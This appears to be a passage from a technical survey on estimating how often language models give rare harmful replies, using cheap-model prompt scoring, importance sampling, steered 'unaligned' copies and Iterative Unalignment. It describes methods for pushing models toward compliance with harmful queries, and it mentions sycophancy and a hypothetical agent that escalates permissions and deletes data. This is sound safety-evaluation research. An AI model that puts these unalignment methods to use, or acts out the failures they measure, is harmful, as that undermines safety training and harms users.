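Control variates and multilevel estimators run the target model on randomly drawn prompts, so the tester still finds failures only by chance. A tester who first scores the prompts with a cheap model can run the target model more often where failures are likely. Recall matters much more than precision here, so even a cheap model with many false alarms can avoid most runs of the target model.

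### Scoring, selecting and reweighting

The procedure has two stages. Steps 1 and 2 use only the cheap model, and steps 3 and 4 use the target model.

1. Draw a large pool of prompts from the distribution D and score each one with the cheap model. The score can be a yes-or-no flag, such as whether the cheap model failed, or an estimated probability of failure.
2. Give each prompt a probability of selection based on its score. High-scoring prompts get a higher probability, but no prompt gets zero.
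3. Select prompts at random with these probabilities and run the target model once on each.
4. Weight each failure by the prompt's original probability divided by its selection probability, and average over all the runs.

If the tester selects a prompt 20 times as often as plain sampling would, a failure on it counts as one twentieth of a failure. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased even if the cheap model's scores are poor, though poor scores can make it very noisy. The method is importance sampling applied to prompts, with the selection probabilities as the proposal distribution. The tester sets those probabilities, so the method also works on closed models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

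### The square-root rule

Let D(x) be the original probability of prompt x and Q(x) its selection probability. One run contributes D(x)/Q(x) if the target model fails and 0 otherwise. This has mean p and variance

Σ D(x)²q(x)/Q(x) − p²,

where q(x) is the prompt-level failure probability. The tester wants the Q that makes the sum as small as possible. Since the Q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

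Σ D(x)²q(x)/Q(x) ≥ (Σ D(x)√q(x))²,

and the two sides are equal when Q(x) is proportional to D(x)√q(x). The best rule is therefore to multiply each prompt's original probability by the square root of its failure probability. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove this for simulated robots and cars. The variance per run is then (E[√q(x)])² − p².

If one prompt is 100 times as likely to fail as another, the tester should run it only ten times as often. Selecting in proportion to q(x) itself is no better than plain sampling when every prompt has some chance of failing, because the formula then gives the same variance, p(1 − p). Running dangerous prompts more often reduces the noise from them, but the occasional failure on a safer prompt then has a large enough weight to cancel the gain.

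The rule doesn't help with model B from the first section, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts. For model A, which always fails on a few prompts, a perfect score would reduce the variance to zero. If all failures instead come from prompts on which the model fails 10% of the time, a perfect score gives a relative error of 10% with 900 target runs, however rare those prompts are. Using the same score as a control variate would reduce the number of runs needed by only a tenth, because it wouldn't collect more failures the way choosing prompts does.

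### A flag that finds 90% of failures

With a yes-or-no flag, the tester can simply divide the prompts into two groups and decide how many runs each group gets. If group h makes up a share Wₕ of the prompts and the target model fails fₕ times in nₕ runs on it, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕfₕ/nₕ.

Survey statisticians call the best division of runs *Neyman allocation*. It makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ times the standard deviation of a single result in the group. For rare failures, that standard deviation is close to the square root of the group's failure rate, so Neyman allocation is close to the earlier square-root rule. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies Neyman allocation to model evaluation and adapts it as results arrive, since the tester doesn't know the standard deviations in advance.

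Suppose the target model fails once in 10,000 runs, and the cheap model flags 1% of prompts, which hold 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% on flagged prompts and about one in 99,000 on the rest. The products of share and standard deviation are

flagged: 0.01 × √(0.009 × 0.991) = 0.00094

unflagged: 0.99 × √0.0000101 = 0.00315.

The variance per run is the square of their sum, 0.0000167, which is about a sixth of the 0.0001 for plain sampling. Used as a control variate, the flag would remove only 0.8% of the variance, because the reduction depends on recall times precision, and precision here is 0.9%.

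The gain depends heavily on how the tester divides the runs.

| Share of runs on flagged prompts | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 1% (their share of prompts) | 992,000 |
| 23% (best allocation) | 167,000 |
| 50% | 216,000 |
| 90% (their share of failures) | 1 million |

The allocation in the first row is often a good choice for ordinary evaluations. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, simulated evaluations on datasets where people had already rated every answer, using an automatic judge's scores to decide which ratings to reveal. They recommend dividing the answers into groups by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. With ten groups, this captured most of the benefit available from the scores, and adding the best fixed control-variate correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests.

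For rare failures, proportional sampling removes only the variance between groups, which is the same 0.8% that the control variate removes. To do better, the tester has to use unequal allocation. Liu and colleagues found that this sometimes reduced the error more than proportional sampling did, but increased it when the judge gave confident scores to answers on which human ratings varied widely.

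For any flag, the variance falls by a factor of about

1/(√(fR) + √((1 − f)(1 − R)))²,

where f is the share of prompts flagged and R is recall, here the share of the target model's failures that fall on flagged prompts.

| Recall | 0.1% of prompts flagged | 1% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.4-fold | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 8.4-fold | 6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 99% | 59-fold | 25-fold | 6-fold |

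The failure rate p barely affects these figures, so the gain doesn't shrink as failures become rarer if recall and the share of prompts flagged stay the same. Recall limits the reduction in variance to a factor of 1/(1 − R), which is ten at 90% recall, however few prompts are flagged. Raising recall from 90% to 99% by flagging ten times as many prompts leaves the gain at sixfold.

### Why most runs still go to unflagged prompts

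In the main example, 77% of the target runs, about 129,000, go to prompts that the cheap model rates as safe. These runs produce an average of 1.3 failures in total, while the other 39,000 runs produce about 350.

Skipping the unflagged prompts makes the estimate too low by the share of failures that the cheap model misses. In this example, about 11,000 runs on flagged prompts would measure their failure rate to within 10%, but the estimate of p would be 9 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, and running more flagged prompts would not correct it. Dividing by the recall, 0.9, would correct it only if the tester already knew the recall accurately.

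The runs on unflagged prompts also check recall, but the best allocation for 99% recall includes too few of them to do this well. That allocation uses 39,000 target runs in total, about 20,000 of them on unflagged prompts. If recall is 99%, those runs have a 2% chance of producing a failure. If recall were actually 50%, they would still have a 37% chance of producing none. The tester would then report about half the true rate, and the calculated standard error would not reflect the missed failures.

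The rule of three shows that even after 20,000 clean runs, the unflagged prompts could still contribute up to 1.5 failures per 10,000 prompts, which is more than the whole failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that they contribute less than a tenth of the failure rate would take about 300,000 clean runs. A tester can therefore get the 25-fold saving only if they already have good evidence of high recall, for example from earlier versions of the target model.

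Failures on unflagged prompts also need careful checking. In the main example, each one adds 7.7% to the estimated rate, about 30 times as much as a failure on a flagged prompt, so a single mistake by the judge can change the result noticeably. These failures are few enough that a person can read them all.

### What the scoring costs

Finding 39,000 flagged prompts requires scoring 3.9 million with the cheap model. If a run of the cheap model, including judging, takes a twentieth of the compute of a target model run, the scoring takes the same compute as 193,000 target runs, which is more than the 167,000 target runs themselves.

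The tester can reduce the total by testing fewer flagged prompts, because each one takes as much compute as six target runs, one to test it and five to find it. Dividing each group's allocation by the square root of its compute per prompt gives 21,000 runs on flagged prompts and 172,000 on unflagged ones. With scoring included, the total is equivalent to 298,000 target runs, a 3.4-fold saving instead of sixfold. A prompt classifier takes so little compute that it would preserve nearly all of the sixfold saving, if it could match the cheap model's recall.

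A fixed log of prompts may also contain too few flagged ones. A log of a million prompts would have only 10,000 flagged prompts, a quarter of what the best allocation requires. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives the best allocation under this limit. It also covers testers who use the cheap model's predictions as a correction within each group. They should base the allocation on how much the prediction errors vary, not how much the results vary.

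### Multifidelity importance sampling

Engineers divide the work between two models in the same way when they estimate how often a structure will fail. In multifidelity importance sampling, which Chaudhuri and Willcox review, they first run a simplified simulation on a wide range of inputs, such as loads and material strengths. They fit a probability distribution, usually a mixture of several normal distributions, to the inputs where the simplified simulation fails. They then draw new inputs from this distribution, run the accurate simulation on them and reweight the results. Peherstorfer and colleagues use the term "filtering" for the general strategy of using a simpler model to decide where to run an accurate one.

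Errors in the simplified simulation make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because failures are identified using only the accurate simulation. This holds only if every input that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected. A mixture of normal distributions meets this requirement because it gives some probability to every possible input. Testing only flagged prompts does not, because an unflagged prompt that could cause a failure would never be selected.

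According to Chaudhuri and Willcox, control variates suit cases where the cheap model is accurate overall, and importance sampling suits cases where a small region of inputs determines the result. Importance sampling therefore suits rare failures that come from a small set of dangerous prompts. But fitting a distribution is harder for prompts than for loads, because prompts are text, not lists of numbers. Selecting from a pool of existing prompts avoids this problem.

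*Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021) uses the cheap model twice, first to build the proposal and then as a control variate on the selected inputs. In tests on mechanical structures, this reduced the variance by up to 50% more than importance sampling alone.

In Pham and Gorodetsky's simplest example, the target fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 3, and the cheap model fails when it exceeds 2.8. They drew inputs from above a series of thresholds from 1.6 to 2.8. The control variate helped most when the threshold was low, and its benefit disappeared as the threshold approached 2.8. At 2.8, the cheap model fails on every selected input and the inputs all have the same weight, so its result doesn't vary and can't reduce the variance of the estimate. Similarly, every prompt within each of the two groups above has the same flag, so using the flag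 again as a control variate adds nothing. A second signal could still help, such as a detailed risk score within the flagged group.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used this approach on systems trained by trial and error. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. After 300,000 training attempts, the humanoid system typically failed once in 110,000 attempts, so collecting enough failures to train a classifier would have taken longer than training the system itself.

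They trained the classifier on failures from earlier in training, when the systems were weaker and failed much more often. The training records already contained these failures, so collecting them took no extra work. The classifier predicted the probability of failure from the stage of training and the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

To find a single failure, they sampled a batch of starting conditions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed. To estimate the failure rate, they accepted each random starting condition with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then reweighted the results.

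| Task | Attempts with random testing | Attempts with the classifier | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The first two rows give medians over five trained systems, and the last two give the attempts needed to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Using the classifier reduces the number of attempts far less when estimating the rate than when searching for a failure, because an estimate requires sampling every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. The 14-fold and 34-fold reductions still imply that the classifier found nearly all the important kinds of failure. If it had rated many real failures as very unlikely, their large weights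 would have made the estimate much noisier.

The classifier also worked better than rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, rerunning those conditions took about 10,000 attempts to find a failure. In one case it found none, because the system had learned to handle all of those conditions but could still fail on others.

The predicted probabilities only need to be accurate relative to one another. If the final system fails under the same starting conditions as its earlier versions but 1,000 times less often, the selection probabilities are the same after rescaling. The method becomes unreliable if the final system fails in new ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will then often be too low when there are few samples. As a safeguard, they suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several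 failures, which at most doubles the computation.

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) later used the same kind of classifier for learned controllers and trained it only on failures from the last phase of training. A language-model developer could do something similar by training a classifier on prompts that cause failures in earlier checkpoints or in copies with weakened safety training. After running the weaker models once to collect these prompts, the developer could score millions of prompts with little compute. The main uncertainty is whether the safety-trained model's remaining failures resemble those of its weaker versions as closely as they did in these simulated systems.

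### Active testing of language models

In machine learning, "active testing" means using a second model to choose test questions, usually to reduce the number of answers that people have to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to Llama 2 models on text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues showed the second model a few labeled examples, then used it to predict which questions would give the target model the highest loss, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are. They selected those questions more often and weighted the results to correct for this.

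Using the cheap model to choose test prompts reduced the error of the estimated average loss by 32% across four datasets, compared with random selection. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for choosing prompts to test the 70-billion-parameter version. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also worked, despite coming from a different model family.

One of their experiments was closer to the problem here, because the labels were already available and the aim was to run the target model on fewer questions. Selecting questions by the small model's own loss beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

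Active testing performed badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model guided the testing of a model of the same size on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels, which they found on 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss. Removing such reviews solved the problem. Both models were probably confident and correct about these reviews, so the method rarely selected them and gave them very large weights when it did. A judge's errors on unflagged prompts could distort an estimated failure rate in the same way.

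*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds a control variate to this method. The control variate is an approximate loss for each item in the pool, calculated from a cheap model's labels. The paper also changes the selection rule to favor items whose true loss is likely to differ greatly from the approximate loss, rather than items whose loss is high.

The experiments compared the methods with 500 labels on four regression datasets and two image-classification datasets, repeating each test 1,000 times. The combined method usually had the lowest error, and its confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with no more labels than the alternatives needed. On the image datasets, active testing without the control variate did worse than random selection, probably because the model guiding the selection predicted the losses poorly. Using the control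 variate with the old selection rule also worked less well than making both changes.

To avoid extreme weights, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix a small amount of uniform random selection into the rule. If someone testing for rare failures made 10% of their selections uniformly at random, no failure could count for more than ten times its weight under plain sampling. But none of these active-testing experiments involved rare failures. They measured error as an average loss, to which most items contribute something. If failures occurred at a rate of one in 10,000, 500 labels would usually contain none.

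### Searching for failures without estimating their rate

The robotics method of Parashar and colleagues mainly aims to find failures so that developers can fix them. It starts with scenarios unlike those already tested, then uses the corrected results of a simulator or other cheap system to predict which will cause severe failures. It clusters the most dangerous scenarios and tests one from each cluster, so the tests don't all repeat the same failure.

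Across four tasks, the method reportedly found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. With a budget of 30 tests on a walking robot, about 60% of the scenarios it chose were failures, compared with 50% for a competing method. For the most severe failures, the figures were 20% and zero.

The benefit depended on how well the cheap system matched the target. In a test of how well a car's vision system detected other vehicles, the correlation between the two was about 0.5, and adding the first system's results raised the share of failures the predictor identified from 18% to 49%. In a driving-planner test, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and adding the results helped little.

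The share of failures among these tests is almost useless for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use. The method picks the highest-ranked scenarios instead of sampling them with known probabilities, so reweighting can't correct the result. A tester who wants both a varied set of failures and an estimate of p has to choose some prompts at random, from a pool that includes those the cheap model rates as safe.

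## Sampling from an altered copy and reweighting the results

Choosing prompts well doesn't help when the target model rarely fails on any single prompt. The tester can sample replies from a model that fails more often on the same prompt, then reweight each reply by how likely the target is to write it, relative to that model. This is importance sampling over outputs, with the failure-prone model as the proposal. It is one of the few methods that could help with model B from the first section, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts.

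### The estimate and the ideal proposal

Fix a prompt. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model replies with the text y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge marks y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The prompt-level failure probability is

q = Σ P(y)h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y),

where the sums run over all possible replies. The second form only multiplies and divides by Q(y), but this turns q into an average over the proposal's replies. The tester can therefore draw n replies from the proposal and calculate

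q̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight, which works like the prompt weights in the previous section. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target model can. A tester who draws a new prompt from D for each run, instead of fixing one, gets an estimate of p.

The ideal proposal is

Q*(y) = P(y)h(y)/q,

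which is the target model restricted to its failures. It writes only harmful replies, and it writes each one 1/q times as often as the target model does. Every weight then equals q, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this proposal directly, because that would require knowing where all the failures are. But it shows that a good proposal should fail often, and that its failures should occur in the same proportions as the target model's own.

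Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into these two parts. Let r be the proposal's failure probability. Let χ² be the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative error is then

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]/n.

The first term is large if the proposal rarely fails, and the second is large if it makes some failures much more common than others. The true probability q appears in neither term. If the proposal fails on 10% of runs and all its failures have the same weight, 900 runs give a relative error of 10%, whether q is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. If χ² is 10 instead, the same relative error requires 10,900 runs.

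### Why long replies need so many samples

The weight of a reply is a product with one factor per token:

w(y) = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] × [P(y₂ | y₁)/Q(y₂ | y₁)] × [P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)/Q(y₃ | y₁, y₂)] × …

The weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, so small differences between the models compound over a long output. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is about 17,000. If each is 5% lower, the weight is about one in 28,000. Only generated tokens contribute factors, so a long prompt adds none.

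*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the same instability in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually avoid it by weighting each token separately. A tester can't do this because it would bias the estimate of q.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples the method needs. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the actual one:

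D = the average of ln[Q*(y)/Q(y)] over the target model's own failures.

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. They prove that the number of samples needed to get close to q, as a ratio, is roughly

e^D.

This is because a typical failure of the target model is about e^D times rarer under the actual proposal than under the ideal one. With far fewer than e^D samples, the typical failures don't appear, so the estimate is almost always too low. With far more samples, they appear often enough for the weights to average out.

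The divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply. At 0.05 nats a token, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 10 nats, and the tester needs about 22,000 samples. Doubling the divergence per token to 0.1 nats raises the total to 20 nats and squares the number of samples needed, to about 500 million.

The same rule applies to plain sampling, which uses the target model as its own proposal, so D is ln(1/q) and e^D is 1/q. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* and show that any proposal with a smaller divergence than the target model must also produce harmful outputs at least as often. A proposal saves samples only if it is closer to the ideal than the target model is, so its D must be below ln(1/q).

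| Failure probability | Divergence of plain sampling | Same divergence per token, 200-token reply | Same divergence per token, 10,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 nats | 0.069 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 nats | 0.104 | 0.0021 |

On 200-token replies, a proposal with a mismatch of 0.05 nats per token needs about twice as many samples as plain sampling for a one-in-10,000 failure, but about 45 times fewer for a one-in-a-million failure. The last column is relevant to models that reason at length or work through long tasks, where the proposal has to be almost identical to the original model at nearly every token.

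These figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses flips of a fair coin to estimate an average over 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 0.082 nats per flip, or 8.2 in total, which gives an estimate of about 3,700 samples. But the log weights typically differ from their average by about 4 nats, so the right number could be about 50 times higher or lower. Calculating the sample size from the variance instead gives 2.8 million, because a few extremely rare and large weights dominate the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the variance can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

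### Smaller and distilled models as proposals

Because of the exponential rule, smaller models from the target's family are unpromising proposals. They differ from the target in word choice, sentence structure and level of detail, and these differences increase the divergence even though most have nothing to do with harm. A model of a different size probably diverges from the target by at least 0.1 nats a token, which is already too much for replies of a few hundred tokens. A small model can still be useful for choosing prompts, because only its failures matter there.

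A distilled student can match the target model's wording more closely. But a student trained on the target model's ordinary replies also learns its refusals, so it may not fail often enough to be useful. A student that has lost some of its safety training would fail more often, but its harmful replies could be quite different from the target model's.

Researchers have used students as proposals for other purposes. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a student to imitate a sharpened version of its teacher, which favors the teacher's most probable texts. Over a block of only 64 tokens, the log weights of two candidate texts could differ by about 37 nats, a factor of about 10¹⁶. Adjusting the student's temperature to match the sharpening removed most of this difference, and the effective sample size during training was then 39% to 64% of the number of samples. This suggests that a student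 can be a good proposal over short stretches of ordinary text if developers train it for that purpose.

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also uses a small model as a weighted proposal for a larger one, but to generate text faster. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a smaller or distilled model as the proposal for estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs.

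A separate model also has to meet two technical requirements. The first is that its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, must match the target model's. If the two models split text differently, the tester can't compare their probabilities token by token, and would have to add up the probabilities of every token sequence the target model could have used to produce the same text. Counting only one sequence would make P(y), and therefore the estimate, too low. This requirement rules out most models from other developers.

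The second requirement is support, which means the proposal must give some probability to every harmful reply that the target model could produce. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero. But common sampling settings discard the least probable tokens at each step, so a proposal that uses them might never produce certain harmful replies. A tester should sample from the proposal's full distribution. They should calculate P(y) with the settings that the target model uses in deployment, and preferably with the same inference engine, because Price and colleagues measured differences between engines.

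Combining several proposals reduces the risk of missing texts that one of them rarely produces. In *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, Rowan and Khisti (2026) use several smaller models to draft reasoning steps for a larger one. The balance heuristic, a standard way to weight such drafts, divides the target model's probability by the average probability under all the proposals. A text then gets a very large weight only if every proposal rarely produces it. Rowan and Khisti show that this weighting is optimal in their setting, and that it protects against relying on a single draft model that can't produce some texts that the larger model can.

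### Steering the target model

The remaining candidate is an altered copy of the target model. The copy has the same tokenizer and assigns nearly the same probabilities to most tokens, so the divergence can stay small. Because the copy is as large as the target model, each run takes as much compute, and all the savings have to come from needing fewer runs.

Angell and colleagues make their proposals by activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations as it writes without changing its weights. They steer toward compliance and can vary the strength. Stronger steering makes harmful replies more common but less like the ones the target model would write, so the best strength is usually below the maximum.

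They bring the steered copy closer to the target model in two ways. One is to mix the two models' probabilities for each token. The mixture can produce any reply the target model can, but this limits the weights only weakly. If half of each probability comes from the target model, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2, so the limit for a 200-token reply is 2^200, or about 10^60. Drawing 10% of complete replies from the target model, and using the combined probability in the weight, would cap every weight at 10, as uniform selection does for prompts.

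The other way is to let the steered copy write only the first few tokens and have the unaltered target model finish the reply. After the switch, the two probabilities in each factor are the same, so the factor equals 1. If the copy writes the first 20 tokens of a 200-token reply, only 20 of the weight's 200 factors can vary. Like coupling, this should work best when the opening words determine whether the model complies.

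To choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point, they use the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation:

1. Generate replies with many randomly chosen settings.
2. Judge each reply and calculate its importance weight.
3. For each candidate setting, calculate how probable the harmful replies would be under it, giving each reply its weight.
4. Choose the setting that makes these replies most probable.

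This minimizes an estimate of D, the divergence that determines the number of samples in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. Step 3 doesn't require generating new replies, since a model can score an existing reply in a single pass. Angell and colleagues chose one setting for each target model using 10% of the queries, then used it for all the queries. In a comparison with 500 samples per query, the chosen setting had a lower error for every target model than the fixed steering strengths they tried.

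They tested the method on the five open models and 313 harmful queries described in the first section. For each query, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with a reference value, the share of failures in 10,000 plain samples. The two generally agreed, and the weighted estimates approached the reference values much faster than plain sampling did. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. With 500 plain samples, there would be only a 5% chance of getting even one such failure.

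The comparison can't confirm that the method works for much rarer failures. In 10,000 plain runs, a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs only once on average. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no failures in 10,000 runs, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. For example, a query with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 enters the comparison only if plain sampling happens to find a failure, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are far lower. For one query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply five times in a trillion runs, which is too rare to check with any feasible number of plain runs.

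High estimates are easier to check. For each of 100 queries, the paraphrase with the highest estimated probability was run 100 times without steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these paraphrases produced at least one harmful reply, compared with 11% of the original queries. The corresponding shares were 64% and 17% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 31% and 5% on Phi-4. The weighted estimates therefore correctly identified many of the wordings that make failures common.

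They also tested the method on prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. Twenty leading questions invited sycophancy, and another 20 invited hallucination, for example by asking about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. A judge model scored replies by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50 out of 100. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. They chose questions that would provoke the behavior because ordinary prompts would have produced too few failures for a reference count.

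As with failures on unflagged prompts, a single mistake by the judge can distort the estimate. Suppose the target model almost always refuses and the steered copy refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal as harmful among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.002. If the true probability is one in 10,000, that error is 20 times as large. A tester should have a person read every flagged reply with a large weight.

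The method requires access to the target model's weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later versions might need only control over the start of the reply and access to the token probabilities. They also explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and conversations, where the weight includes the factors for all the reasoning tokens and all the model's turns. The limits in the last column of the table above therefore apply. The proposal could also be a model interpolated between the target model and a variant with less safety training.

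### Iterative Unalignment

Steering requires examples of the harmful behavior, and the cross-entropy step requires failures among the trial samples. For a one-in-a-billion failure, a tester may have neither. Yang and colleagues therefore train the proposal without examples of the failure. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, gradually changes the weights of a copy of the target model.

During training, they replace the judge's verdict with a smoother signal that rises as a failure becomes more likely. If the failure is the appearance of a certain word, for example, the signal is the average log-probability the copy gives that word at each step. Each round of training samples replies from the current copy and adjusts the copy's weights to increase the signal minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The final estimate still uses the judge's verdict to identify failures, so an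 imperfect signal doesn't bias it.

If the penalty is too small, the copy learns to produce the failure in only a few ways, and if it is too large, the copy hardly ever fails. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training using the effective sample size. They calculate this from all the replies until failures make up at least 10% of a batch, and then from the failures alone. They raise the penalty when the weights are more uneven than a chosen target allows, and lower it otherwise. Among failures, the effective sample size divided by the number of failures is 1/(1 + χ²) on average over many samples, so adjusting the penalty this way controls the second term in the variance formula.

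They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a certain token in 10, 30 or 50 tokens of generated text, and some events were as rare as one in a billion. For example, the word "Sorceress" appears in GPT-2's continuation of "Once upon a time" with a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

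These events have no safety meaning, but their probabilities are known. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that the token comes next. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears, or over the whole run if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million runs gave estimates within about 1% for the rarest token events. Failures defined by a judge have no comparable reference.

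The main accuracy standard was that 95% of repeated estimates should be within a factor of ten of the truth, which Yang and colleagues express as a quantile log error of 1. This is much looser than a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling meets the factor-of-ten standard with about 3/q runs, enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Event on GPT-2 Small | Probability | Plain runs needed | Weighted runs needed | Compute saving, including training |
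|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token within 10 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| Rare token within 50 tokens | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three words in a fixed order | 1.25 in 1 million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 in 1 million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three very common words in a fixed order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times more compute) |

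The first two rows are geometric means over ten tokens each. In the second row, the method took about 37 minutes on one GPU, while plain sampling would have taken about 25 days. For GPT-2 tokens in this range of probabilities, the average saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy standard plotted, the strictest being accuracy to within a factor of about three.

Training one proposal for GPT-2 took as much compute as about 46,000 plain runs. At the factor-of-ten standard, the method therefore saves compute only for events rarer than about one in 15,000, unless the tester can reuse the proposal. In the test that most resembles a judge, a simple classifier scores each text for profanity. At the strictest cutoff, the event had a probability of about one in 12,000 on GPT-2 and one in 16,000 on Gemma-2. The weighted estimates needed only 64 runs on GPT-2 and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with 35,000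 and 47,000 plain runs. But based on the training compute measured for each model, training alone would have taken more compute than plain sampling.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2, which needed about four times as many weighted samples as GPT-2 for rare tokens within ten tokens of text. Yang and colleagues suggest that its vocabulary, which is five times as large, may be part of the reason. Events that could happen in more ways were also harder to estimate. For example, three words can appear in six different orders, and the proposal has to cover them all. Real failures can usually happen in far more ways than that, so the savings for them seem more likely to be close to those in the third and fourth rows, or smaller.

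Changing the weights worked better than the simpler alternatives they tried. Training only a steering vector gave higher errors on 50-token texts, and cross-entropy searches over steering vectors gave no measurable saving for rare tokens in texts of that length. Their version of the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which repeatedly copies promising partial replies, did slightly worse than plain sampling. They didn't test Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs examples of the event, so the two approaches have never been compared on the same failures.

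### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

An estimate can be badly wrong even when the proposal fails often and its failures have nearly equal weights. This happens when the proposal makes one kind of failure common but leaves another rare, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage.

Suppose the target model fails on a prompt in two ways. It complies openly in 6 of 100,000 replies, and it refuses but then gives the harmful information in 4 of 100,000, so its true failure probability is 10 in 100,000. A steered copy complies openly in half of its replies, but refuses and then gives the information in only 1 of 100,000.

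A tester who draws 1,000 replies from this copy finds about 500 cases of open compliance, each with a weight of about 0.00012. The estimate is therefore 6 in 100,000, with a calculated relative error of about 3%, and the effective sample size among the failures is close to its maximum. But there is a 99% chance that the sample contains none of the second kind of failure, in which case the estimate is 40% too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

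In the other 1% of tests, a single reply of the second kind appears with a weight of 4. It adds 0.004 to the estimate, making it about 40 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased because these rare large errors balance the common small ones. But a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

The divergence is also misleading here. D is about 4.3 nats, which suggests that fewer than a hundred samples would be enough, but it is an average over both kinds of failure, and the well-covered kind lowers it. Beh and colleagues prove a more exact condition, that the number of samples must be much larger than Q*(y)/Q(y) for nearly all of the target model's failures. This ratio is 40,000 for the second kind of failure, so the tester would need several times that many samples, more than plain sampling would take to find the same failures.

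The training signal can cause under-coverage in Iterative Unalignment. Yang and colleagues argue that the signal needs high recall but not high precision, as with a low-compute model that selects prompts. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a signal that rewards any deletion command covers every such failure, and the only drawback is that many samples turn out to be harmless. Rewarding only one particular command would leave failures involving other commands as rare as before, or make them rarer. In a small experiment, they trained a proposal to produce one word and then used it for events that also involved other words. The error was larger for events further from what the proposal had learned.

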